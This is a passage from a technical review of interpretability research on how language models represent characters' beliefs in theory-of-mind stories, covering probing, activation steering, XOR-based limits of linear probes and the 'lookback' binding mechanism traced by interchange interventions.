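The intervention does little damage elsewhere. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 57.5% to 57.7%. A more relevant test would check whether the steered model still says that the pitcher holds almond milk, but the team doesn't report this separately. The nearest figures come from ToMi, the benchmark on which Sclar and colleagues tested their external tracker. Steering with the joint direction from BigToM raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, and on all questions from 66.0% to 67.9%.

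### From the belief to the action

Some BigToM questions ask what the character will do next, which requires the model to infer her belief and combine it with what she wants. These questions were hard for models at the time. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 81% of those about the resulting actions, and GPT-3.5 scored 69% and 19%.

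The team used the joint direction from the belief questions to steer Mistral on the action questions. The share of cases in which Mistral answered both versions correctly rose from 0.26 to 0.33, while a random direction left it at 0.26. When the character had missed the change, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.40. A joint direction derived from the action questions raised the share for both versions to only 0.31, so the belief direction transferred about as well as one could expect.

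This is weak evidence of integration. Accuracy on false beliefs rose by 33 percentage points and accuracy on the actions by 10, so for most characters the steered model still predicted an action that doesn't fit the belief. Also, as with the belief options, one action option suits the earlier state and the other suits the current one, so a push towards the earlier state would improve both scores even if the model never derived an action from a belief.

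BigToM also has questions in which the model must infer the character's belief from her action. On these, the same steering raised the share of questions that Mistral got right in both versions from 0.16 to 0.22, and left DeepSeek's share almost unchanged, at 0.28 compared with 0.29.

### The same probes on twelve more models

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, applied the approach to 12 models. Six were the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned. Pythia's training text is public, so the team could rule out that those models had learned from BigToM. They could not rule this out for Llama-2, which came out after BigToM. They read the residual stream at the last token instead of the individual heads.

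Oracle probes approached 100% accuracy within the first layers, and even the smallest Pythia model reached 95%. A model that small probably doesn't follow the stories very well. A simpler cue could explain the result, because the true statement usually names the state mentioned last.

Protagonist probes worked only from the intermediate layers on, and their accuracy varied much more between models. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama-2's training on nearly seven times as much text. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and up to 26 in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but made little difference to the largest Llama-2.

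A probe trained on large activations may memorize its training examples. On Llama-2-70B, a probe has up to 16,385 adjustable parameters. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for memorization with control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score on the real task may reflect its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the protagonist labels, accuracy fell to chance. This left a clear gap for Llama-2 but not for Pythia, whose accuracy on the real labels was too low.

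The team concludes from the shuffled-label control that the probes aren't picking up spurious patterns, but the control can't show this. In Hewitt and Liang's design, each word keeps its random label wherever it occurs, so a probe that has memorized the labels can use them on new sentences. Shuffled story labels follow no such rule, so a probe should score at chance on new stories no matter how much it has memorized. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every cue in the text, so the control would have come out the same if the probe had been using some reliable cue instead of Noor's belief.

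As a second control, Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activations to 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A small number generally preserved most of the probe's accuracy. Using fewer components gives the probe fewer parameters with which to memorize, and the result suggests that the information it uses occupies a small part of the stream.

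They also varied the prompt. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered protagonist accuracy, as did adding a statement from an unrelated story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story didn't help, although it should have. Only stating Noor's initial belief outright helped. Oracle accuracy stayed high throughout, falling to about 95% with the unrelated statement. The protagonist probes therefore meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion less well than the oracle probes do.

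### Steering with the difference between two answers

For steering, Bortoletto and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. They ran the model on each story twice, once followed by a positive completion and once by a negative one, such as the true and the false belief. The steering vector for a layer is the average difference between the activations:

v = mean of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

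Here a is the layer's activations, p is the story, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the two completions. While the model processes an answer, the team adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at every token after the prompt.

This worked much better than steering individual heads. For Llama-2-70B, it raised the share of belief questions answered correctly in both versions from 78% to 95%, while inference-time intervention left the share at 78%. The same vectors raised the model's score from 48% to 73% on actions and from 32% to 83% on inferring beliefs from actions. Llama-2-13B-chat improved from 47% to 91% on beliefs, but only from 38% to 54% on actions.

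A model that always named the earlier state would get one version of every story wrong, so the 95% can't come from simply pushing the model towards that answer. But because the vector comes from comparing two completions, it might partly encode what makes an answer correct, and not only a character's perspective. In one control, the team replaced the swap with an event that changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play, and steering improved every model's answers there too. They take this to show that steering does no harm, but a general push towards correct answers could also explain it.

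The team evaluated each model without steering, with inference-time intervention and with contrastive activation addition, but did not test a random vector for comparison. They report the best result for each column separately, often with a different layer or steering strength, so one model's false-belief score and both-right score may come from different interventions. Choosing the best setting for each score also inflates the results unless the team chose it using other stories.

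### What the protagonist probe could be reading

The protagonist label depends on whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Let t = 1 if the statement is true and s = 1 if she saw the swap, with 0 otherwise. Noor believes the statement exactly when t = s. This is the negation of exclusive-or (XOR), where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. XOR and its negation are equally hard for a probe, because reversing the sign of the probe's output turns one into the other.

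Suppose the activations encode t and s separately, so that a linear probe can only weigh them and add them up. Its score is then αt + βs + b, and it answers "Noor believes this" when the score is positive. To get all four rows of the first table right, it needs

- α + β + b > 0 (she saw the swap, and the statement is true)
- b > 0 (she missed it, and the statement is false)
- α + b < 0 (she missed it, and the statement is true)
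- β + b < 0 (she saw it, and the statement is false)

Adding the first two conditions gives α + β + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives α + β + 2b < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four. Such a probe can classify at most three of the four rows correctly, or 75%. Logistic regression would do worse on balanced data, because neither fact predicts the label by itself and the best-fitting weights on both are zero.

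A linear probe that scores above 75% is therefore using information that the network has already combined. This is the strongest defence of the probing results, and it fits the layer pattern that Bortoletto and colleagues found. In the early layers, probes could easily decode whether the statement was true, but probes for the protagonist's belief scored below chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which can push scores below 50% when the data are balanced and the splits are small. If a cue coincides with the label too often by chance in the training portion, it must coincide with it too rarely in the rest.

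In Mistral, the best head averaged 78.3%, only slightly above the 75% that the appendix by Zhu and colleagues tests the heads against. That head scored 80.7% when characters saw the change and 76.2% when they missed it. A rule that gets three of the four rows right would score perfectly on one of these groups and no better than guessing on the other, so the head seems to carry a noisy version of the combination.

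However, the defence doesn't extend to the steering result. The four-way probe doesn't need a feature that combines t and s. Each row of the table is one pairing of t with s, so a linear classifier can separate all four if the activations encode both. The joint direction, towards "Noor believes this statement, but it is false", could simply represent "the statement is false, and Noor missed the change". Only the protagonist direction requires the combined feature, and steering Mistral along it had no effect.

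A combined feature doesn't have to be a belief, either. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) looked for combinations that a model would have no reason to compute. He took statements about which country a city is in, half of them with a "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the others. In the residual stream of Llama-2-13B, a linear probe could detect with near-perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. When he shuffled the model's weights, each word was still detectable by itself, but the probe for the combination reached at most 75% accuracy, so its earlier accuracy depended on something the model had learned in training.

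He also found that probes could read the XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true". This XOR is close to the protagonist label, because the BigToM stories in which Noor misses the swap say that she "does not see" it. A probe could score well by reading the XOR, even if the model did not represent what Noor believes.

One commenter on Marks's post suggested that such combinations could arise from interference. Suppose the same attention heads bring both facts about Noor's story to the last token. A head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so giving more to "does not see" leaves less for the milk. The activations that mark a statement as true would then differ slightly depending on whether she saw the swap. If the difference is consistent enough, a probe can detect the combination even though the model never uses it.

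Other commenters had less success. One tried the test on another model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for each feature alone exceeded 90% accuracy, but probes for the combination reached at most 75%. Others reported that in the smallest Pythia model, probes for the combination beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. Models evidently don't represent every combination this clearly, so the protagonist probes could still be reading an accidental one.

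Principal components are of limited help in excluding accidental combinations of features. In Marks's data, "Alice" varied mainly along the third component and "not" along the first, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth. Accidental combinations may therefore be fainter than features the model uses, but keeping 100 components, as Bortoletto and colleagues did in one version of their control, retains these combinations too.

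ToMi is a better check because its characters miss an event by leaving the room, with no statement that they do "not see" it. Zhu and colleagues found that the heads whose four-way probes did best on BigToM also tended to do best on ToMi (correlation 0.86), though the probe directions were only moderately similar. The correlation counts against an explanation that depends on the word "not", but both sets of stories would still share the cue that the character missed the event.

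A feature that combined "missed the event" with the truth of the statement would give the right label in all of these stories, because the characters' beliefs depend only on those two things. It would fail if someone told Noor about the swap afterwards, since she would then know about the almond milk without having seen the swap. Training a probe on the existing stories and testing it on ones like that would show whether it decodes her belief or only whether she was watching.

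### Newer models

The 14 models in the two studies date from around 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, all smaller than Mistral-7B. It used only BigToM's questions about inferring a belief from an action, because small models were already close to perfect on the others. Steering could hardly improve these models' answers to the question about Noor's belief, but researchers could still test whether interfering with the activations makes correct answers wrong.

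A follow-up study, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), trained protagonist and oracle probes on the heads of models that process video as well as text, such as LLaVA-Next-Video. The probes accurately decoded the protagonist's belief from many heads, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found only a small group of heads where this worked. The difference could come from the models, but video may also provide other cues to what a character has seen.

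In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) studied Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which people negotiate or try to persuade each other. They saved one layer's activations from the model's run on a dialogue, inserted them into a second copy of the model, and asked that copy what each speaker believed, wanted or intended. Unlike Noor, these people speak, so any belief found in the activations is harder to interpret.

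The method worked best with early layers, while the protagonist probes on Noor's story needed the middle ones. In the negotiations, the copy of Llama-3-8B identified the first speaker's beliefs 24% of the time from the first layer, 25% from the best layer and 9% from a late one. At the first layer, the model has barely begun to process the text, so the copy probably received something close to the original dialogue and worked out the beliefs on its own. If so, the result shows where the text is easiest to recover but gives little evidence of where the model represents a belief.

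Li and colleagues then trained small additions to the early layers so that the second copy would give the right answers. They call this steering, although it changes the model's weights instead of adding a fixed direction. After training, the copy identified the first speaker's desires from the late layer 51% of the time, up from 2%, and the model itself negotiated better. Because the training used the correct answers about the speakers' mental states, it may have added this information to the late layer, so we can't infer from the gain whether the original model represented it there.

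## How a model retrieves what each of two characters believes

The probing and steering studies did not show how a model gets from a story to its answer about a character. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole process, from the words that introduce a character to the word the model answers with. They mainly used interchange interventions, so for most steps in their account they predict how the answer should change when they replace a particular activation.

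### Bob, Carla and two containers

The team wrote its own stories, called CausalToM. In the basic version, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither of them speaks. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in the bottle or the cup. Bob believes the bottle holds beer. He doesn't know what Carla did, so he has no belief about the cup, and the right answer to a question about what he believes it holds is "unknown".

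Another version adds two sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, he believes that the cup holds coffee, while she still has no belief about the bottle.

The prompt gives the model the rules before the story. The model must track each character's beliefs and answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. A character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it.

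Prakash and colleagues wanted to change one element of a story at a time, which is hard with BigToM. In one BigToM story, someone opens a gate and releases a flood, and the rest of the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut. The CausalToM templates have slots that the team can fill independently from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (what the objects contain).

Even these stories are difficult for many models. The team tested 15, and only three of the instruction-tuned models exceeded 80% accuracy in both versions. The table compares these three with two smaller models.

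| Model | Neither character sees the other | Story states who can see whom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

The team chose the last three for its experiments and did most of the work on Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

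A story with two people and two drinks creates a binding problem, because the model has to track which drink belongs to which person. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then had them name the city where one of them lives. Nothing in a model's training links this Alice to France, so the link must be in the activations.

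Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each name and each country an abstract label, a *binding ID*, and that items which belong together get the same label. They found that the activations at a country behave like a sum of two vectors:

activation = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) represents the country, and b(k) is the label of the k-th pair. If this is right, researchers should be able to exchange the labels without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference b(1) − b(0) by averaging over many passages, then added it to the activations at the first country and subtracted it from those at the second. Before the exchange, LLaMA-30B answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. Afterward it answered at most 3% correctly, because it gave each person the other's city. Exchanging only the labels on the names had the same effect. When they exchanged both sets of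 labels, the names and countries matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

In another test, researchers altered the position information that the model attaches to its tokens, so that the two names in effect traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't finding the country by its position in the text.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the labels mainly encode order. A small subspace encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and editing the activations along it changes which attribute the model assigns to which entity. Prakash and colleagues call these labels *ordering IDs*. Dai and colleagues left open which parts of the network use them.

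The study of beliefs builds on a 2024 finding about entity tracking, the ability to follow which object has which property as a text goes on. According to the study's project page, Prakash and others found that models track entities mainly by position-based references, and that a late step turns such a reference into the word it refers to.

### Source, address, pointer and payload

Prakash and colleagues call the pattern they found in CausalToM a *lookback*. It works much like a cloakroom, where the attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to the coat and gives the other to the guest. When the guest comes back with her half, the attendant looks for the coat with the same number.

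In the network, the ticket is an ordering ID. Attention heads copy this ID from the token where it originates, the *source*, to two other tokens. One copy, the *address*, sits at a token in the story alongside the *payload*, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, sits at a later token, where the model needs the payload.

An attention head brings the two copies together. It computes a vector called a query from the residual stream at the later token t, and a vector called a key from the stream at each earlier token s. The weight that it gives to token s is proportional to

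exp(q · k / √d)

where q is the query at t, k is the key at s, and d is their length. If the pointer and the address produce a query and a key that match closely, the head gives most of its weight to the token with that address and copies the payload from it. The two copies of the ID need not be identical, as long as they match once the head has turned them into a query and a key.

Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A model can't prepare answers to every possible question about a story as it reads, but it can store labelled information at certain tokens and retrieve what it needs when a question arrives.

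### A question about Bob, layer by layer

Suppose the question is "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" As Llama-3-70B-Instruct reads the story, it marks Bob as character 1, the bottle as container 1 and beer as drink 1. Carla, the cup and coffee each get the ID 2. The model copies the IDs of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they serve as an address. That token then holds those two IDs, its own drink ID and the word itself.

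When the question mentions Bob and the bottle again, the model retrieves their IDs and passes them to the last token, the colon after "Answer", where they serve as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer", but the model retrieves only the ID "drink 1" as the payload. Prakash and colleagues call this step the *binding lookback*.

In the next step, the *answer lookback*, "drink 1" becomes the pointer. It matches the same ID at the token "beer", and the payload is now the word itself. The last token therefore retrieves information from "beer" twice, first the drink's ID and then its name.

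| Layers (of 80) | Token | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | Character 1, container 1 |
| 33–38 | "beer" | Copies of both IDs, next to drink 1 |
| By 34 | Last token | Copies of both IDs, taken from the question |
| 34–52 | Last token | Drink 1 |
| 52–56 | Last token | The model exchanges "drink 1" for the word |
| After 56 | Last token | "beer" |

These ranges are the layers where replacing an activation had the predicted effect. The same information could also be present at other layers without affecting the answer.

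The team first ran a coarser experiment. They asked the model about Bob after a story in which David had filled the bottle, and it answered "unknown". Inserting the activations at "Bob" from a run on the usual story changed the answer to "beer". Similar tests on the containers and drinks showed that information about the character and the container reaches the last token first, and that information about the drink replaces it in later layers. These experiments did not show what the information consists of.

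### Why the patched answer is "beer"

The most informative experiment tests what information the last token encodes before it encodes a drink. It uses a question about Carla and two stories, which the May 2025 preprint gives in full.

| | Original story | Donor story |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob fills a bottle with beer | Carla fills a cup with tea |
| Second event | Carla fills a cup with coffee | Bob fills a bottle with water |
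| Question | What does Carla believe the cup contains? | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| Answer | Coffee | Tea |

The team ran the model on both stories and copied the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, from the donor run into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. By then the residual stream at the last token encodes the drink itself, so copying it also copies the donor's drink.

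Copying the activation at layers between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". Carla doesn't believe that the cup holds beer in either story, and the donor story doesn't mention beer, so the copied activation can't have carried the word. It must have carried a reference that the later layers resolved in the original story. The right answer in the donor story is the first drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

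The test works because the two stories introduce the characters in opposite orders. If Carla had come second in both, a reference to the second drink would still have produced "coffee", and the exchange would have seemed to do nothing. The result also rules out a reference by name. If the last token had held a reference such as "whatever Carla put in the cup", the original story would also have produced "coffee".

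This experiment can't determine whether the pointer refers to "drink 1" or to "the drink that belongs to character 1 and container 1", because both lead to beer. According to Prakash and colleagues, the last token exchanges the IDs of the character and the container for the drink's ID at around layer 34.

The model might also have said "beer" only because the exchange disrupted its answer and the original story has just one other drink. But a disrupted model could also have said "unknown", and a general disruption wouldn't explain why the same exchange produces "tea" a few layers later. The team also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where a disrupted model would have two wrong drinks to choose from, and reports the same mechanism.

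The same exchanges also worked when the team replaced a small subspace and left the rest of the stream as it was:

h = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o and h_c are the streams from the original and donor runs, W keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and I − W keeps the rest. In the preprint, exchanging at most 30 of the stream's 8,192 dimensions was enough for either the pointer or the drink. However, the team found these subspaces by training a selection of directions to produce the predicted answer, so the full-stream exchanges are better evidence.

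### Changing one copy of an ID or both

Two further experiments test the binding lookback. In the first, the donor story contains the same two events in reverse order. The team replaced the streams at "beer" and "coffee" in the original story with the streams at the same words in the donor story. The words stay the same but their IDs change, so "beer" now has the address "character 2, container 2", which matches the IDs of Carla and the cup in the original story. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model answered "beer", most reliably when the team made the replacement between layers 33 and 38.

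For the second, the team changed the IDs at their source, the words for the characters and containers in the story. The donor story again introduced Carla first, but with new drinks. Replacing the streams at these words left the answer at "coffee". The lookback account predicts this because the address and the pointer are both copies of the source, so they change together and still match.

The team then made the same replacement while holding the streams at the drinks fixed, so the address kept its old IDs and only the pointer changed. The answer became "beer" when the replacement was made between layers 20 and 34.

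These two results are strong evidence for two copies. If the information had travelled along a single path, from "Carla" to "coffee" to the answer, holding the drinks fixed would have blocked any effect of changing the source. Instead, holding them fixed made the effect appear.

The team also examined the attention heads' weights and found heads in the later layers whose queries draw strongly on the subspace that holds the answer pointer, as one would expect from the account. It then repeated the full-stream exchanges on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same pattern in both.

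### When one character can see the other

To study stories that state who can see whom, the team started with one in which neither character can see the other. In the example from their conference slides, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*, Karen fills a flute with soda and Max fills a jar with coffee. The model answers "unknown" when asked what Karen believes the jar contains. In a second story, the donor, one character can observe the other. The team copied activations from the donor run into the original run and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee".

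| Tokens replaced | Layers at which the answer changes |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and the answer prompt | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Prakash and colleagues explain the pattern with a *visibility lookback*. The model creates a *visibility ID* at the sentence about who can see whom. Up to layer 23, all the relevant information is in that sentence, so replacing it is enough. The model then keeps one copy of the ID there as an address and sends another to the later tokens as a pointer. After layer 31, the model has retrieved the payload at the later tokens, and replacing them is enough.

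Between layers 24 and 31, the team must replace both the sentence, which holds the address, and the later tokens, which hold the pointer, for the two to match. If it replaces only one, the model retrieves nothing and still answers "unknown".

A simpler explanation also fits. The model may move the information from the sentence to the question gradually, over several layers and heads. Midway through, part of it would have arrived and part would still be in the sentence, so replacing either alone might be too little to change the answer. Replacing both would still change it, because together they include every token from the visibility sentences to the end of the prompt. The team has no experiment here like the one in which holding one copy fixed changed the answer, so the evidence for the visibility lookback is weaker than for the binding lookback.

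The researchers are unsure what its payload is. They prevented the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, then let it attend again one layer at a time. Blocking either the sentence about the observed character's action or the first visibility sentence made the interventions less successful. This is partly because, until about layer 15, the model still has to bring the characters' IDs into the second visibility sentence. But the success rate stayed low after that layer, particularly when they blocked both sentences. They speculate that the payload contains the observed character's ID, which the model then uses to find the drink.

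If they are right, the model doesn't need a separate record of Bob's belief about the cup, because when Bob can see Carla, the model could answer a question about him from the record of what Carla did. SymbolicToM, the external belief tracker, instead writes each event into the graph of every character who witnessed it. But with only two characters, Carla's ID has the same effect as a label for "the other character", or as a signal that the model can report what is actually in the cup.

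### Ignorance and false belief

The characters in the CausalToM stories have no false beliefs, because each container is filled once and its contents never change. When Bob or Carla is unaware of something, the right answer is "unknown". The basic stories therefore test whether a model recognizes what a character doesn't know.

The experiments can't separate Bob's belief about the bottle from the fact that he filled it with beer. The model could use the same route from Bob and the bottle to "beer" to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Running the same exchanges with that question would show whether any part of the route depends on the word "believe". A model could answer every question about the basic stories by checking whether the character and the container have the same number, then giving the drink if they do and "unknown" if they don't.

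How the model arrives at "unknown" is also less clear than how it arrives at a drink. The team's pseudocode describes what happens when the pointer matches one of the two addresses, but not when it matches neither. Several experiments provide evidence about this case. For example, changing the ID of the character in the question changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink, which suggests that the model outputs "unknown" when no address matches.

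The evidence on false belief comes from an appendix in which Prakash and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, the source of the story about Noor and the milk. The most relevant test exchanges activations between stories in which the character noticed the change and stories in which she missed it. If Noor missed the swap, the exchange should change the answer from "oat milk" to "almond milk", and if she saw it, the exchange should do the reverse. The team found this effect up to layer 17 when it replaced the activations for the sentence about whether the character noticed, after layer 26 when it replaced those for the question, and at every layer when it replaced both. These ranges are similar to those for CausalToM.

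The exchange works in both directions, so a general push towards the earlier state can't explain it, although such a push could explain much of what steering did to DeepSeek. Something in the sentence about noticing determines whether the model reports the current state or the earlier one, which is no longer true.

Another test repeats the "beer" experiment. In Noor's story the answer is "almond milk", the second state mentioned. The donor is an unrelated story whose answer is its first state, "thrilling plot". Copying the last token's stream from the donor between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. Copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot".

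These results fill part of the gap by showing that a pointer can select an outdated state and that the sentence about what the character noticed helps determine which state the model selects. But they don't show that the model links the outdated state to Noor. The appendix doesn't repeat the experiments on the binding address and its source. With a single protagonist, the model may not need such a link, because it could use "state 1" if the story says she missed the change and "state 2" otherwise.

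Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They also found that the model uses quite different subspaces for the two sets of stories, even when the information seems to play the same role. The last token holds a pointer to the correct state in both cases, but an edit designed for Bob's bottle might have no effect on Noor's pitcher. This difference counts against treating the pointer as a general representation of belief under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, which requires one decoding method to work across topics.

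### Longer stories and other routes to the answer

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. That is enough to establish an effect this consistent, since a true rate below about 95% would be unlikely to produce 80 successes out of 80. A bigger limitation is the lack of variety, because the stories come from four templates. The team also used only stories whose questions the model had already answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds on stories of this kind but not what goes wrong when it fails.

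In longer stories, with three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models did well when no character could see another, but none was reliable when some could. The team therefore traced the mechanism only in the easier version, so nobody knows whether the visibility lookback extends to a third character.

Ordering IDs may also matter less in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined how nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, retrieve linked items in ten tasks. Retrieval by order worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle, where the models compensated with two other mechanisms. A lexical mechanism finds the answer through the word linked to it, so "Carla" might lead to "coffee", and a reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer word. CausalToM favours retrieval by order because its stories have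 only two characters, which leaves nothing in the middle. A model reading a novel with thirty characters would presumably rely more on the other two mechanisms.

Later research supports the more general claim that models keep such links in small subspaces. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) identified a subspace that predicts an index for the relations in a text. Its structure remained largely intact when the researchers removed or shuffled parts of the text, and steering along it still changed the answers. The study concerns ordinary facts, such as who lives in which country, so it supports the account of binding but adds no evidence about belief.

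A text can also state a belief directly. Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, accept that models use a lookback to derive a belief from what a character did and saw, but report that a stated belief, such as "Anna believes that the flask holds tea", ends up in the same place in the network without one.

### What the model stores before the question

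Part of what Prakash and colleagues found passes the test of persistence. The IDs stored at the token "beer" can't depend on the question, because that token comes before it. However, the model first assembles a pointer from the names in the question, and the drink that answers it reaches the last token only between layers 52 and 56.

At "beer", the model stores a link between Bob, the bottle and the drink, which could equally be a belief of Bob's or a record of what he did. When Bob can observe Carla, the story says so only after it mentions her coffee, so the stream at "coffee" can't encode that he knows about it. The model has to combine the two facts at the visibility sentence or later, and the experiments don't establish whether it does so before the question.

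The prompt further weakens the evidence on persistence. The instruction to track each character's beliefs comes before the story, so it may lead the model to prepare for a question about them. The experiments don't show whether the model would form the same links while processing a story for another purpose.

The mechanism looks like bookkeeping, with labelled entries and a procedure for finding the right one. But the answer to every CausalToM question is either a drink named in the story or "unknown", so the model never has to infer anything new from Bob's beliefs. A simulation of Bob could use the same lookbacks to retrieve his beliefs before reasoning from them.

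## Separating what a character believes from what is true

In the basic CausalToM stories, no character believes anything false. Steele, Wen and Han's *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses texts in which a belief and a fact conflict: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The next word should be "blue" after "Anna thinks the cup is" and "red" after "In fact the cup is". The team wanted to find out what in the network determines which color the model predicts.

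The paper concludes that the model uses two separate mechanisms, both small subspaces of the residual stream. A *value slot* holds a colour in the same form whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes is real. A *router*, at the end of the question, determines which of the two colours the model reports.

Most of the experiments use base versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Base models have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and on these texts they often name whichever colour came last. Each prompt therefore began with a few solved examples, worded differently from the test text so that the model couldn't learn to copy from one kind of sentence. The belief and the fact also appeared in random order. With these prompts, when asked about Anna, the models named the colour she believed was right in 82% to 100% of cases and the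 true colour in at most 3%.

### Learning which directions to swap

Researchers must know which directions make up a subspace before they can swap it between two runs, but they can't tell in advance which directions encode a colour. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns these directions by gradient descent.

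Take one text in which Anna believes the cup is blue and a donor text in which she believes it is red. The search starts from a few random directions and copies the donor's values along them into the run on the first text:

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_d − h)

Here h and h_d are the streams from the original and donor runs, the columns of R are the chosen directions, and RRᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. The remaining layers then run, and the search measures how probable "red" is as the answer. It adjusts R, but not the model's weights, to make "red" more probable, and repeats this with many other pairs of texts.

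Finally, the researchers test R on texts that were not used in the search. If the answer still changes to match the donor, the subspace controls the answer. In the original method, the researchers also have to choose how many directions to include, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that choice part of the search. The subspaces in the belief study have eight directions.

The search can return any directions that change the answer, so a successful swap is weak evidence of what they encode. In an early example, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, but on closer inspection it decomposed into representations of the words themselves.

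For this reason, the more informative experiments apply a learned subspace to a question it was not trained on. The team expresses the result as a fraction of the subspace's effect on its own question, with the effect of a random subspace as the baseline:

transfer = (effect on new question − random effect) / (effect on own question − random effect)

A transfer of 1 means the subspace controls the new answer as well as the one it was trained on, and 0 means it does no better than random directions.

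### Stated and inferred beliefs

The sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" states Anna's belief directly. In another version, the text says only that Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue and didn't see it repainted red, so the model has to infer her belief from what she saw. The team trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs, then tested each on the other kind.

On the base models, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In Qwen2.5-14B, it was 0.74 from stated to inferred beliefs and 0.79 in the other direction. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace for inferred beliefs still worked well on stated ones (0.89), but transfer from stated to inferred beliefs fell to 0.47. The team suggests that tuning adds something specific to inferring beliefs, which a subspace trained on stated beliefs would miss. The instruction-tuned OLMo-2 shows hardly any of this imbalance,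 so it can't be a general effect of tuning.

The two subspaces overlap in only about three of their eight dimensions, and even those are only partly aligned. Researchers compare subspaces by the cosines of the angles between their closest directions, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 that they are perpendicular. The three closest pairs had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59, and the rest were below 0.1. The overlap is real, because two random sets of eight directions in a stream this large would be nearly perpendicular.

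If the model infers a character's belief from what she saw, changing what she saw should change the answer. The team tested this by editing the text rather than the model's activations. In the original version, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When the edited text said that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the answer changed to Ben's colour in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and nearly as often or more often for the other two models. When the text stated a character's belief directly, adding a sentence afterwards about who saw what left the answer unchanged in every case for Qwen and in 95% of cases for Mistral.

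So the model uses different mechanisms for the two kinds of belief. The team assumes that it handles inferred beliefs with the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, but editing a text shows only that the answer depends on what Carol saw, not which parts of the network compute this.

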